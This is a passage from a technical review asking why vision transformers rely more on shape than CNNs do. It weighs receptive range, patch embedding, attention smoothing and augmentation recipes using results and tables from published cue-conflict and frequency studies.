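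If a longer range makes a network use shape more, Swin should rely less on shape than a plain ViT. It did in cue-conflict tests by Kim and colleagues and by Cutler and colleagues, although the ViT in the second study had trained on far more images. Together with the RepLKNet results, these findings suggest that a network with a longer range gives shape more weight when shape and texture conflict, whether or not it uses attention.

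When no other cue contradicts shape, a network can evidently learn to recognise it well without long-range attention, by building up contours from small neighbourhoods. On REFINED-BIAS, Swin was more sensitive to shape than the plain ViTs, although its attention has a shorter range. Long-range attention is therefore more likely to explain the ViTs' weaker preference for texture than to give them an ability to recognise shape that CNNs lack.

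## Whether cutting the image into patches produces shape use

Patching could favour shape in two ways. A ViT turns each square of pixels into a token in a single linear step, which may discard the fine detail that makes up texture, leaving the network worse at recognising it. Alternatively, dividing an image into a few hundred blocks may make it easier to learn how the blocks relate, and so how an object's parts fit together, which would make the network better at recognising shape. Both would raise the shape-bias ratio, so that ratio alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

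### How much detail a patch embedding can keep

A colour patch with side $P$ holds $3P^2$ values. Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *FlexiViT*, write each of the $d$ numbers in its embedding as the dot product of the patch $x_i$ with a learned set of weights $\omega_k$:

$$e_i^k=\langle x_i,\omega_k\rangle,\qquad k=1,\dots,d .$$

This gives $d$ equations in $3P^2$ unknowns. If $3P^2$ of the weight sets are linearly independent, which requires $d\ge 3P^2$, one could solve for every pixel, so the embedding loses nothing. ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers for each patch's 768 pixel values, so it can keep everything. ViT-S/16 has only 384 numbers for the same 768 values. ViT-B/32 has 768 numbers for 3,072 values, so it must compress each patch to a quarter of its size.

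Compression would probably affect texture first. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so most of the variation in a patch comes from gradual changes, and dropping the finest pattern loses the least. But the model is trained to predict labels rather than to reproduce the patch, so a compressed token may keep a texture that helps to identify the class. ViT-B/16 may also lose a texture even though its tokens have room for it.

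The three sizes of DeiT provide a rough check on whether compression causes shape bias. All three use 16-pixel patches, but their tokens have 192, 384 and 768 numbers, so DeiT-tiny has to compress each patch the most and DeiT-base doesn't have to compress it at all. If compression were the main cause, DeiT-tiny should have the strongest shape bias. Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, found the opposite on the cue-conflict images, where shape bias was 29.37% for tiny, 38.26% for small and 42.32% for base. But the models also differ in size, and *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that larger ViTs have a stronger shape bias, so the difference in size could hide a small effect of compression.

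### Patches without attention

If patching matters by itself, a network with patches but no attention should also use shape more than a CNN. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) introduced such a network. It embeds patches as a ViT does and then arranges the tokens in a table, with one row per patch and one column per channel. One step in each layer processes the rows separately, like the per-token step of a ViT. The other processes the columns separately. If $x_c$ is a column, which holds one number from each patch, this second step computes (leaving out normalisation)

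$$x_c'=x_c+W_2\,\sigma(W_1x_c),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each number in the new column can depend on every patch in the image. *MLP-Mixer* compares the step to a depth-wise convolution with a receptive field that covers the whole image. A Mixer therefore separates patching from attention but not from range, because it combines all positions from the first layer on. Its matrices can also have negative entries, so it isn't limited to averaging tokens as a softmax is.

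Morrison and colleagues tested two Mixers, four CNNs and fourteen transformers, all pretrained. They took the weights from DeiT's public release and from timm, a public library of models, but don't state the training data. The last column of the table is therefore partly inferred from the standard releases of the time.

| Network | Patch side, in pixels | Shape bias | Probable training data |
|---|---|---|---|
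| ResNet-50 | none | 26.17% | ImageNet-1k |
| Swin, tiny | 4 | 25.21% | ImageNet-1k |
| Swin, small | 4 | 27.43% | ImageNet-1k |
| DeiT, tiny | 16 | 29.37% | ImageNet-1k |
| DeiT, small | 16 | 38.26% | ImageNet-1k |
| DeiT, base | 16 | 42.32% | ImageNet-1k |
| Mixer, base | 16 | 36.90% | uncertain, perhaps ImageNet-1k |
| Mixer, large | 16 | 38.64% | uncertain, perhaps ImageNet-1k |
| Swin, base | 4 | 36.39% | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |
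| Swin, large | 4 | 40.20% | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |
| ViT, base | 16 | 49.10% | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |
| ViT, large | 16 | 55.35% | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |

The guess about the Mixers is based on their accuracy. The large Mixer scored 68.25% on ImageNet and the base Mixer scored 72.53%. A larger network usually does worse than a smaller one only when it has too little training data.

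Both Mixers score 11 to 12 points above ResNet-50 on shape bias and about the same as DeiT-small, so a network can have a ViT-like shape bias without attention. Patching might not be the reason, because the Mixers also combine information from across the whole image and are trained with heavy augmentation, and either could have the same effect. They are also less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, so part of their higher shape bias may come from recognizing texture less well.

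Training data probably accounts for much of the difference in scores among the transformers. ViT-base and DeiT-base have the same architecture, yet their scores differ by seven points. The largest jump in the Swin family, from 27% to 36%, comes where the training data probably changes, although the network also grows from 50 to 88 million parameters. The two smaller Swins start by cutting the image into 4-pixel patches but score about the same as ResNet-50, which suggests that patches of this size have little effect on shape bias.

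### Patches with convolutions

ConvMixer, the network in *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022), splits the image into patches, but each layer combines information only from nearby patches. After the patch embedding, it repeats a block in which a depth-wise convolution mixes neighbouring positions and a 1 by 1 convolution mixes channels. The version with 21.1 million parameters uses 7-pixel patches and 7 by 7 filters. Each patch holds 147 values and becomes a token of 768 numbers, which is more than large enough to hold fine texture. A 224-pixel image gives a grid of 32 by 32 tokens. Each filter reaches three tokens in each direction, so information takes eleven layers to cross the grid.

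In the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, ConvMixer depended much more on local shape than the ViT did. EfficientNetV2, a CNN of similar size that starts with overlapping filters, is a closer comparison. With local shape suppressed, EfficientNetV2 kept 42% of its accuracy and ConvMixer kept 44%. With texture suppressed, EfficientNetV2 kept 90% and ConvMixer kept 82%. Cutting the image into patches therefore did not make ConvMixer noticeably less dependent on either cue than an ordinary CNN.

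This test measures something different from shape bias, so the ConvMixer and Mixer results aren't directly comparable. The two networks also differ in patch size, range and training. Still, ConvMixer's result would be hard to explain if patches of any size were enough to make a CNN behave like a ViT.

### Adding patches to a CNN

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, added features of transformers to CNNs, first separately and then together. They trained nearly all the smaller networks with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept their computation close to that of DeiT-S. One test measured accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, which the networks had not trained on. Its textures come from paintings and don't indicate a competing class, so accuracy on it is closer to a measure of shape sensitivity than of shape bias.

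ResNet-50 scored 9.9% on this test and DeiT-S scored 16.2%, although they were close on ordinary ImageNet, at 78.4% and 79.8%. Both models were trained with the same recipe, so the gap of about six points must come mainly from the architecture.

Wang and colleagues used four modified ResNets, all with depth-wise convolutions. In three of them, each block widens its input fourfold before narrowing it again (an "inverted" block). In two of those three, the depth-wise filter is also moved towards the start or the end of the block. The table shows percentage accuracy on Stylized ImageNet.

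| CNN | Original | 4-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches | Overlapping first layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 10.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Inverted | 10.8 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Inverted, filter early | 12.9 | 13.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| Inverted, filter late | 12.1 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

With 16-pixel patches, the gain was 4.1 to 6.4 points, which brought all four CNNs level with DeiT-S or above it. Wang and colleagues conclude that patching contributes greatly to ViTs' robustness.

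The other columns suggest a narrower conclusion. A ResNet's normal first layers and 4-pixel patches both shrink the image by a factor of four, so replacing the layers with patches removes the overlap between filters but keeps the grid at 56 by 56. This raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. When Wang and colleagues trained their final models with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.6 points, so a gain this small could be chance.

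The last column shows the reverse case, in which four 3 by 3 convolutions, each moving two pixels at a time, shrink the image by a factor of 16. Their filters overlap, but the grid is as coarse as with 16-pixel patches. Accuracy on Stylized ImageNet was within a point of the patch version in all four networks. Wang and colleagues describe these layers as less helpful than patches, which is true of their test with noise and blur. On Stylized ImageNet, however, nearly all of the gain comes from the coarse grid rather than from cutting the image into separate pieces.

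A coarse grid could help either by extending the reach of early filters or by discarding detail. A 3 by 3 filter in the first block spans about 12 pixels of the image on a 56 by 56 grid, but 48 on a 14 by 14 grid. Detail could be lost because the first stage of these CNNs is only 96 channels wide. If the patch embedding has that width too, it must compress the 768 values in a 16-pixel patch to 96, whereas a 4-pixel patch has only 48 values and needs no compression.

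Differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs are some evidence against loss of detail as the cause of the gain on Stylized ImageNet. With 16-pixel patches, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points. With the overlapping layers, it fell by no more than 0.6 points, yet the gain was almost the same. So if the patches lose information that matters for photographs, the gain doesn't require that loss.

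Wang and colleagues also enlarged the depth-wise filters to 11 by 11, or to 7 by 7 in the network with the plain inverted block, where larger filters made training unstable. In each block, they removed two of the three activation layers, which apply a simple nonlinear function, and two of the three normalisation layers, which rescale the features.

| CNN | Original | Fewer activation and normalisation layers | Those changes plus larger filters | 16-pixel patches plus larger filters | All three changes |
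|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 10.6 | 11.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Inverted | 10.8 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| Inverted, filter early | 12.9 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 20.2 |
| Inverted, filter late | 12.1 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 18.9 | 19.3 |

Removing layers added 1.0 to 2.1 points, but only when the remaining activation layer was in the right place. In the network with the early filter, keeping only the third activation layer reduced Stylized ImageNet accuracy from 12.9% to 8.9% and ordinary accuracy from 79.7% to 68.7%. Larger filters added 0.2 to 2.7 points to the networks with patches. Wang and colleagues found that enlarging the filters alone generally helped, but the benefit levelled off at the largest sizes.

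With all three changes, every CNN scored above DeiT-S, but without the coarse first layer, the other two left every CNN below it. Having the original CNNs learn from DeiT-S's answers during training left them at 10.2% to 14.1%, so the coarse first layer helped these networks far more than copying a transformer's answers did. However, ConvNeXt-T reached 18.9% with patches only 4 pixels wide, so a coarse first layer isn't the only way to a high score, although ConvNeXt-T's training may have differed.

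### Changing the patch size of a ViT

Three studies compared ViTs with different patch sizes on cue-conflict images, and in all three, models with larger patches relied more on shape relative to texture. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that ViTs with 32-pixel patches named the shape more often than ViTs with 16-pixel patches, and that patch size mattered more than model size. They suggest that a larger patch preserves more of an object's shape. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* reports the same pattern for DeiT-B: texture misled the 32-pixel version less.

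Beyer and colleagues came closest to holding training fixed. Their FlexiViT is a single ViT trained with a randomly chosen patch size at each step, from 8 to 48 pixels. It resizes one set of patch weights, so the same trained network can process an image in small or large patches. Larger patches gave it a higher shape bias. Separate ViT-B models trained in the same way with 16-pixel and 30-pixel patches had shape biases similar to FlexiViT's at those sizes, so the result doesn't depend on the resizing.

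The rise came mainly from FlexiViT matching the texture less often, not from it matching the shape more often. This supports the idea that coarse patches make texture harder to use, but gives little support to the idea that they improve shape recognition. The two 2021 studies did find more shape answers with larger patches. But a network has to name some class, so when texture becomes harder to recognise, some of its answers may shift to the shape even if it recognises shapes no better.

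FlexiViT's results on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, also suggest that larger patches do not improve shape recognition. A version trained on ImageNet-1k scored 37.2% on these pictures with 8-pixel patches, 35.8% with 16-pixel patches and 28.1% with 48-pixel patches. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a smaller proportion, from 85.1% to 75.0%. If larger patches had made the network better at using shape, unfamiliar textures should have reduced its accuracy less.

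Wang and colleagues' CNNs did the opposite, gaining 1.3 to 3.5 points on ImageNet-R with 16-pixel patches. They had extra blocks to make up for the smaller grid, whereas FlexiViT does less computation when its patches are large. Each attention head compares every token with every other, so halving the side of each patch gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs to compare. The table shows the effect of patch size on FlexiViT-B with images of 240 by 240 pixels. Its last two columns give computation per image, in billions of operations, and accuracy on ImageNet-21k, which is much harder than ImageNet-1k.

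| Patch side | Values per patch | Tokens | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 192 | 900 | 184.5 | 52.0% |
| 16 | 768 | 225 | 41.9 | 51.3% |
| 24 | 1,728 | 100 | 20.6 | 49.4% |
| 30 | 2,700 | 64 | 15.7 | 47.9% |

None of these comparisons changes patch size alone. When FlexiViT switches from 8-pixel to 30-pixel patches, it has to compress each patch more, but it also processes a fourteenth as many tokens and uses less than a tenth of the computation. Any of these three changes could reduce its recognition of texture.

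Fewer tokens also means fewer relations between patches, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested which of these a ViT needs. When they let patches attend only to nearby patches, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell gradually. Removing the same number of connections at random usually reduced it much more. Relations between neighbouring patches therefore seem to matter most for ordinary classification. This doesn't rule out a benefit from relating distant parts of an object, since a ViT can classify most photographs without using information about how the parts fit together.

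Beyer and colleagues built another version of their network that varies the number of tokens while keeping every patch 32 pixels wide. It does this by changing the spacing between patches, so they overlap when there are many of them. Its accuracy on ImageNet-21k was 47.5% with 64 tokens and 51.7% with 900, almost the same as FlexiViT's at those token counts. The number of tokens therefore matters far more for ordinary accuracy than patch size does. If the overlapping version also matched more textures as its tokens increased, the effect of patch size on shape bias would come largely from the number of tokens. If it matched as few with 900 tokens as with 64, the patch embedding would be the more likely cause.

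## Whether self-attention filters out fine texture

Even if a patch embedding keeps fine texture, later layers may remove it. According to the smoothing hypothesis, self-attention removes it by averaging tokens, which weakens rapid changes across the image, while convolutions strengthen those changes. If rapid changes carry texture and slow ones carry shape, a ViT should rely on shape more than a CNN does.

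### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image. In a photograph of a tabby cat on a woven sofa, the contrast between the dark body and the pale cushions has a frequency of about one cycle per image. The cat's stripes might repeat ten times, and the hairs and the weave fifty times or more. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. A low-pass filter weakens the high-frequency waves, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter weakens the low-frequency ones.

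A row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. By the same reasoning, variation from token to token along a row of 14 patches can't exceed 7 cycles.

### How averaging shrinks differences

Suppose an image has two patches, and one of the numbers in their tokens is 1 for the first patch and −1 for the second. Each token gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.4. If the value map leaves the numbers unchanged, attention outputs

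$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times(-1)=0.2,\qquad 0.4\times 1+0.6\times(-1)=-0.2 .$$

The difference between the tokens falls from 2 to 0.4. Twelve such layers would reduce it to less than a hundred-millionth. A convolution can instead double the difference, from 2 to 4. With a weight of 1 for a patch and −1 for its neighbour, the outputs are 2 and −2.

With the residual connection, or shortcut, the two tokens become 1.2 and −1.2, so the difference grows to 2.4 instead of shrinking. But tokens usually have something in common. If they start at 6 and 4, attention gives 5.2 and 4.8, and the shortcut raises these to 11.2 and 8.8. The average doubles from 5 to 10, while the difference grows only from 2 to 2.4. Relative to the average, the difference falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

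The value map can reverse this. If it multiplies every number by $h$ before the shortcut adds the input, one layer multiplies the average by $1+h$ and the difference by $1+0.2h$. With $h=-0.5$, the tokens 6 and 4 become 3.4 and 1.6. Their difference rises from 0.4 to 0.72 of their average, so the layer sharpens the contrast between them. Positive attention weights alone therefore don't determine whether a layer with a shortcut smooths.

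### What the proofs about oversmoothing assume

Oversmoothing is the tendency of tokens to become more alike with depth. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied a transformer made only of attention layers, without shortcuts or per-token networks, and showed that its tokens all approach the same vector. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) explains that the proof bounds the remaining differences after $l$ layers by an expression with $3^l$ in the exponent, so they can vanish extremely fast.

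Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, question whether that proof states all its assumptions, and they give one of their own in terms of frequency. For any softmax attention matrix $A$ and any channel $z$ of the tokens, they show that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \text{HC}[A^t z]\rVert}{\lVert \text{DC}[A^t z]\rVert}=0 .$$

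DC is the average over all tokens and HC is everything else, so "high frequency" here includes even the difference between the left and right halves of the picture, as well as fine detail. In the limit, the network loses the position of the cat's head and tail along with the fur, so the theorem gives no reason to expect shape to outlast texture.

The theorem also says little about a single layer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues bound the factor by which one attention layer can change the differences between $n$ tokens. If $\alpha$ is the largest absolute attention score before the softmax and $W_V$ is the value map, the factor is at most

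$$\lVert W_V\rVert\sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}} .$$

Because the square root is never below 1, the bound guarantees shrinkage only if the value map shrinks vectors enough. A shortcut adds 1 to the bound, which removes the guarantee. Wang, Zheng and colleagues still argue that fine variation is inevitably diluted, because shortcuts strengthen slow and fast variation alike.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) dispute this in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*. They analyse a network that has a shortcut and uses the same attention and weights in every layer. They prove that its behaviour at infinite depth depends on the value and projection weights, as in the two-token example with a negative $h$. Their proof leaves out normalisation and the per-token networks, so it shows that oversmoothing is avoidable in principle but does not show what happens in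 a trained ViT.

### Measurements in trained networks

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured the filtering directly. They trained a small ViT and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same DeiT-style augmentation for 300 epochs. They then took the Fourier transform of the features after each layer and compared the strength of the fastest variation that the grid can carry with that of the slowest:

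$$\Delta=\log|\hat F(\pi)|-\log|\hat F(0)| .$$

In the ViT, attention almost always reduced fast variation, except in the early layers, where it increased it. The per-token networks increased fast variation. Across the whole network, the ViT tended to reduce fast variation and the ResNet to amplify it. Attention also reduced the variance between positions, but the other layers increased it by more, and variance tended to grow with depth in both networks. The ViT's tokens were therefore not all converging on one vector.

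Park and Kim also added random noise to the images in one narrow band of frequencies at a time. High-frequency noise reduced the ResNet's accuracy more, while the ViT was vulnerable to low-frequency noise. They equate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, and infer that attention favours shape and convolution favours texture. Both networks were trained with the same augmentation, so augmentation can't explain the difference.

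The two experiments concern different scales, though. The noise test covered pixel frequencies up to 112 cycles per image, while patterns across the ViT's tokens can reach at most 7. The ViT's tolerance of high-frequency noise could come from its patch embedding, which can filter out very fine patterns before the first attention layer.

Results from two other architectures also count against a simple version of the hypothesis. Park and Kim found that attention in Swin generally weakens fast variation too, but Swin mostly lacks the plain ViT's lead in shape bias. The Mixers don't have to average tokens, yet their shape bias is about the same as DeiT-small's. Softmax averaging therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for a ViT-like shape bias.

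A defender could reply that Swin smooths less because its attention is local. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that local attention provably slows the convergence of tokens. Yun, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception*, extend this idea to CNNs. In 240 simulations, they found that large convolutional filters acted as low-pass filters much as attention did, while small ones also passed some higher frequencies. They offer this as the reason large filters raise shape bias. But they used random weights, and training can give a large filter the negative weights it needs to sharpen. Smoothing is also hard to separate from range in their account, since both increase with window size.

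Dovonon and colleagues measured smoothing in released models, using the ratio of all variation between tokens to the tokens' average. The table shows how each type of layer changed this ratio, alongside the shape bias that Morrison and colleagues measured for models with the same names. DeiT3-L is a large model from a later version of DeiT.

| Network | Change from attention | Change from per-token networks | Shape bias |
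|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | −0.96 | +0.26 | 42% |
| ViT-B | −0.54 | +0.06 | 49% |
| ViT-L | +0.01 | +0.62 | 55% |
| DeiT3-L | −1.01 | −0.60 | not tested |

Of the first three networks, ViT-L has the highest shape bias and DeiT-B the lowest, the opposite of the order expected if smoothing by attention produced shape bias. The comparison therefore does not support the hypothesis, though three networks are too few to establish a trend and the ViTs probably had more training data than DeiT-B.

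### Texture inside a patch and detail in a contour

Attention averages across tokens, but a token can describe a pattern inside its own patch. One number in the token might be high for narrow vertical stripes and another for coarse fur. *AttentionViz* (2023) presents a tool for examining attention and tests it on images of stripes that vary in width and angle. One attention head in a ViT with 32-pixel patches separated the tokens by both properties, so information about a fine pattern had passed through the patch embedding in a form that attention could use.

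Averaging such tokens doesn't necessarily remove the texture. If fur covers the whole cat, its patches have similar tokens, and their average still indicates fur. The Gram matrix used to make cue-conflict images also describes texture by summing over positions. Averaging most readily removes information that differs between patches, such as which one contains an ear. A network that only averaged might therefore keep texture and lose the arrangement of parts, which is the opposite of what the smoothing hypothesis predicts.

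Shape isn't confined to low frequencies either. A row of pixels that changes abruptly from black to white and back is a square wave, which is the sum

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x+\frac{\sin 3x}{3}+\frac{\sin 5x}{5}+\cdots\right).$$

The lowest frequencies in an image give the broad light and dark areas, and the higher ones sharpen the boundary between them, so a low-pass filter blurs the outline of a cat along with its fur. Some textures, such as the large patches on a giraffe, have fairly low frequencies.

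### The frequencies that people and networks use

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used critical-band masking to measure which frequencies matter for recognising objects. The method adds noise to one frequency band at a time. If noise in a band makes objects hard to recognise, the observer depends on that band.

The researchers used 1,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, with contrast reduced to a fifth of the original. The noise had four strengths and seven frequency bands, each one octave wide, so the highest frequency in a band was double the lowest. For each band, the researchers found the strength of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. They tested 76 networks and 14 people, who had unlimited time.

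People used a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide, centred on 39.6 cycles per image. Most of the networks' bands were about two to four times as wide, and a narrower band was associated with a higher shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, while width, centre and sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%.

These correlations don't show that attention narrows the band. The values below, calculated from the fitted curves, differ little between ResNet-50 and the ViTs.

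| Observer | Centre of the band, in cycles per image | Width, in octaves |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 4.0 |
| ViT-S | 36 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B | 34 | 3.5 |
| ViT-L | 33 | 3.0 |

The widths for ResNet-50 and ViT-B have standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 octaves, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The paper's main text gives ViT-B a width of only 2.30 octaves, but the curve fitted to ViT-B implies 3.5. The fitted width closest to 2.3 belongs to EfficientNet-L2, a large CNN. The method is also coarse, because it assigns each threshold to one of five levels. ViT-L has the same fitted curve as one CNN, and ViT-S has the same curve as another.

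People and networks depend most on detail at 33 to 40 cycles per image, where one cycle is six or seven pixels wide. Such detail fits inside a single 16-pixel patch, so averaging between tokens does not act on it directly.

Adversarial training is another problem for a causal interpretation. Subramanian and colleagues found that it widened the band, which should go with a lower shape bias, but Kim and colleagues found a much higher shape bias in adversarially trained models.

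### Changing the filtering and measuring shape bias

A more direct test is to remove some frequencies from images and see how a network's answers change. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) applied low-pass filters to ImageNet photographs and found that CNNs depended more on high frequencies than ViTs did. This is evidence that the two families differ, but the difference could come from attention, patching or training.

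In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images and measured shape bias without retraining the networks. Their main model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large ViT trained on captioned images. A blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels raised its shape bias from 60% to 96%, the same as the human score. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised it to 91%. Shape bias rose in almost all the models tested. A ResNet-101 reached 80% with a slightly stronger blur, so removing fine detail can greatly increase shape bias even in a network with no attention.

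The increase may simply reflect worse recognition of texture. ViT-H-14's accuracy across the whole benchmark, which includes sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs, fell from 78% to 72%. The model could still recognise most objects, but it had less information to work with than before.

Blurring the pixels is also very different from averaging tokens. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ keeps the following share of a wave with $k$ cycles across 224 pixels:

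$$\exp\!\left(-2\pi^2\sigma^2\,(k/224)^2\right).$$

ViT-H-14 divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, so variation between its tokens can reach 8 cycles per image. With $\sigma=2.5$, the blur keeps 85% of a wave's amplitude at that frequency and 2% at 40 cycles. The blur therefore removes detail inside the patches and leaves most of the variation between them, whereas attention averages between patches. Wolff and colleagues also found a stronger effect in OpenCLIP models with 14-pixel patches than in those with 32-pixel patches. They suggest that smaller patches make a network depend more on fine texture, which agrees with FlexiViT's results.

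Testing attention itself would require changing how much it smooths and leaving the image alone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built a suitable tool, AttnScale. It splits each attention matrix into a plain average over all $n$ tokens and a remainder, then strengthens the remainder by a learned amount $\omega$:

$$\hat A=\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+(1+\omega)\left(A-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\right).$$

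In the two-token example without a shortcut, setting $\omega=4$ would keep the difference at 2 instead of letting it fall to 0.4. AttnScale and a related method for rescaling features raised accuracy by up to 1.1 points in DeiT and 0.5 in Swin. If smoothing makes ViTs favour shape, a DeiT trained with AttnScale should give more texture answers on cue-conflict images than an otherwise identical DeiT without it. It should also recognise texture better in images with no competing shape.

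## How training changes shape use when the architecture stays fixed

Range, patching and smoothing are all features of the architecture. The remaining candidate cause is the training recipe. Changing the recipe alone has produced ResNet-50 models with shape biases from 13% to 81%.

### What separates the two recipes

The basic ResNet-50 recipe uses photographs that have been randomly cropped and mirrored, each with one correct class. The DeiT recipe adds several kinds of augmentation and regularisation. Two of them, Mixup and CutMix, combine a pair of images $x_a$ and $x_b$ and their labels $y_a$ and $y_b$:

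$$\tilde x=M\odot x_a+(1-M)\odot x_b,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_a+(1-\lambda)y_b .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In Mixup, $M$ equals $\lambda$ everywhere, so the two photographs fade into each other. In CutMix, $M$ is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is the share of the image outside the rectangle. The parts of the recipe could affect the use of shape in different ways:

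- RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as a rotation, a shear or a change of colour or contrast. Changing colours makes an object's surface less reliable as a cue, which should favour shape.
- Mixup makes the contours and textures of both objects fainter, so it is hard to predict which cue it favours.
- CutMix may favour texture. If a rectangle of cat fur covers 30% of a picture of a car, the target is 30% cat and 70% car, so the network learns to judge how much of the image each class covers, and texture covers most of a cue-conflict image.
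- Random erasing removes a rectangle, which discourages dependence on any single part. It could favour texture, which survives in the rest of the image, or shape, if the network learns to use more of the outline.
- Label smoothing asks for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. It doesn't alter the image, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour either cue.
- A longer schedule gives the network more time to learn cues that are harder to use than texture.

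For ResNet-50, modern recipes of this kind do not raise shape bias. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured a shape bias of 21% with the original recipe. A modern recipe from the torchvision library lowered it to 17% while raising accuracy on photographs from 76.2% to 80.3%. Another, called A3, gave 13%, the lowest value among their 48 networks. These results agree with those for the eight recipes that Kim and colleagues tested. However, the parts of a recipe can have opposite effects on shape bias, so a small total effect doesn't mean that each part has a small effect.

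### Cropping, colour and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested many of these choices one at a time, starting with random cropping, which even the basic recipe includes. The usual method keeps between 8% and 100% of a photograph's area, with every share equally likely, and resizes the result to 224 by 224 pixels. About 46% of crops therefore show less than half of the photograph. Such a crop may contain plenty of a cat's fur but little of its outline.

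Training with a fixed centre crop instead of random crops raised shape bias in all four CNNs tested. It rose from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet, from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG16, from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 23.1% to 27.9% in Inception-ResNet v2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 3 to 9 points.

Most of ResNet-50's gain in shape bias came from an increase in shape answers. These rose from 11.7% to 16.3% of cue-conflict images, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 41.1%. The fall in texture answers alone would have raised shape bias only to 22.2%. The outlines missing from random crops are a plausible reason for the difference, but random crops also magnify objects, while the cue-conflict images show each object whole. Central crops may help partly because they bring the training images closer in scale to the test images.

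Hermann and colleagues then kept random cropping and altered the appearance of half the training images. Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Colour distortion raised it to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and an edge filter to 24.8%. Rotating images by multiples of 90 degrees left it almost unchanged at 19.4%.

Cutout, which resembles random erasing, gave a shape bias of 21.4%. With central crops, however, it lowered shape bias from 25.2% to 20.3%, so blanking out part of an image doesn't consistently favour shape.

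The useful changes could be combined. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it. "Stronger augmentation" means altering three quarters of the images instead of half, and "longer training" means 270 passes through the data instead of 90. The last two columns show accuracy on drawings of ImageNet classes and on Stylized ImageNet, neither of which the network had trained on.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Photographs | Sketches | Stylized ImageNet |
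|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
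| Longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Shape answers more than tripled, while the share of images answered by either shape or texture stayed at about 60%, so shape answers had largely replaced texture answers. Recognition of sketches and stylized images also improved, but only up to the row with larger crops. Between that row and the last, shape bias rose by another 13.5 points without any clear gain on either test. The later changes seem to have made the network choose shape more often when the two cues conflicted, without improving its ability to recognise objects from their shape.

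Higher learning rates also led to more shape answers in a separate set of ResNet-50s trained on 16 broad categories. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness in training works somewhat like noise in the images. They also found that texture answers in Inception-ResNet v2 peaked very early in training and then declined, which fits the idea that longer schedules favour shape answers.

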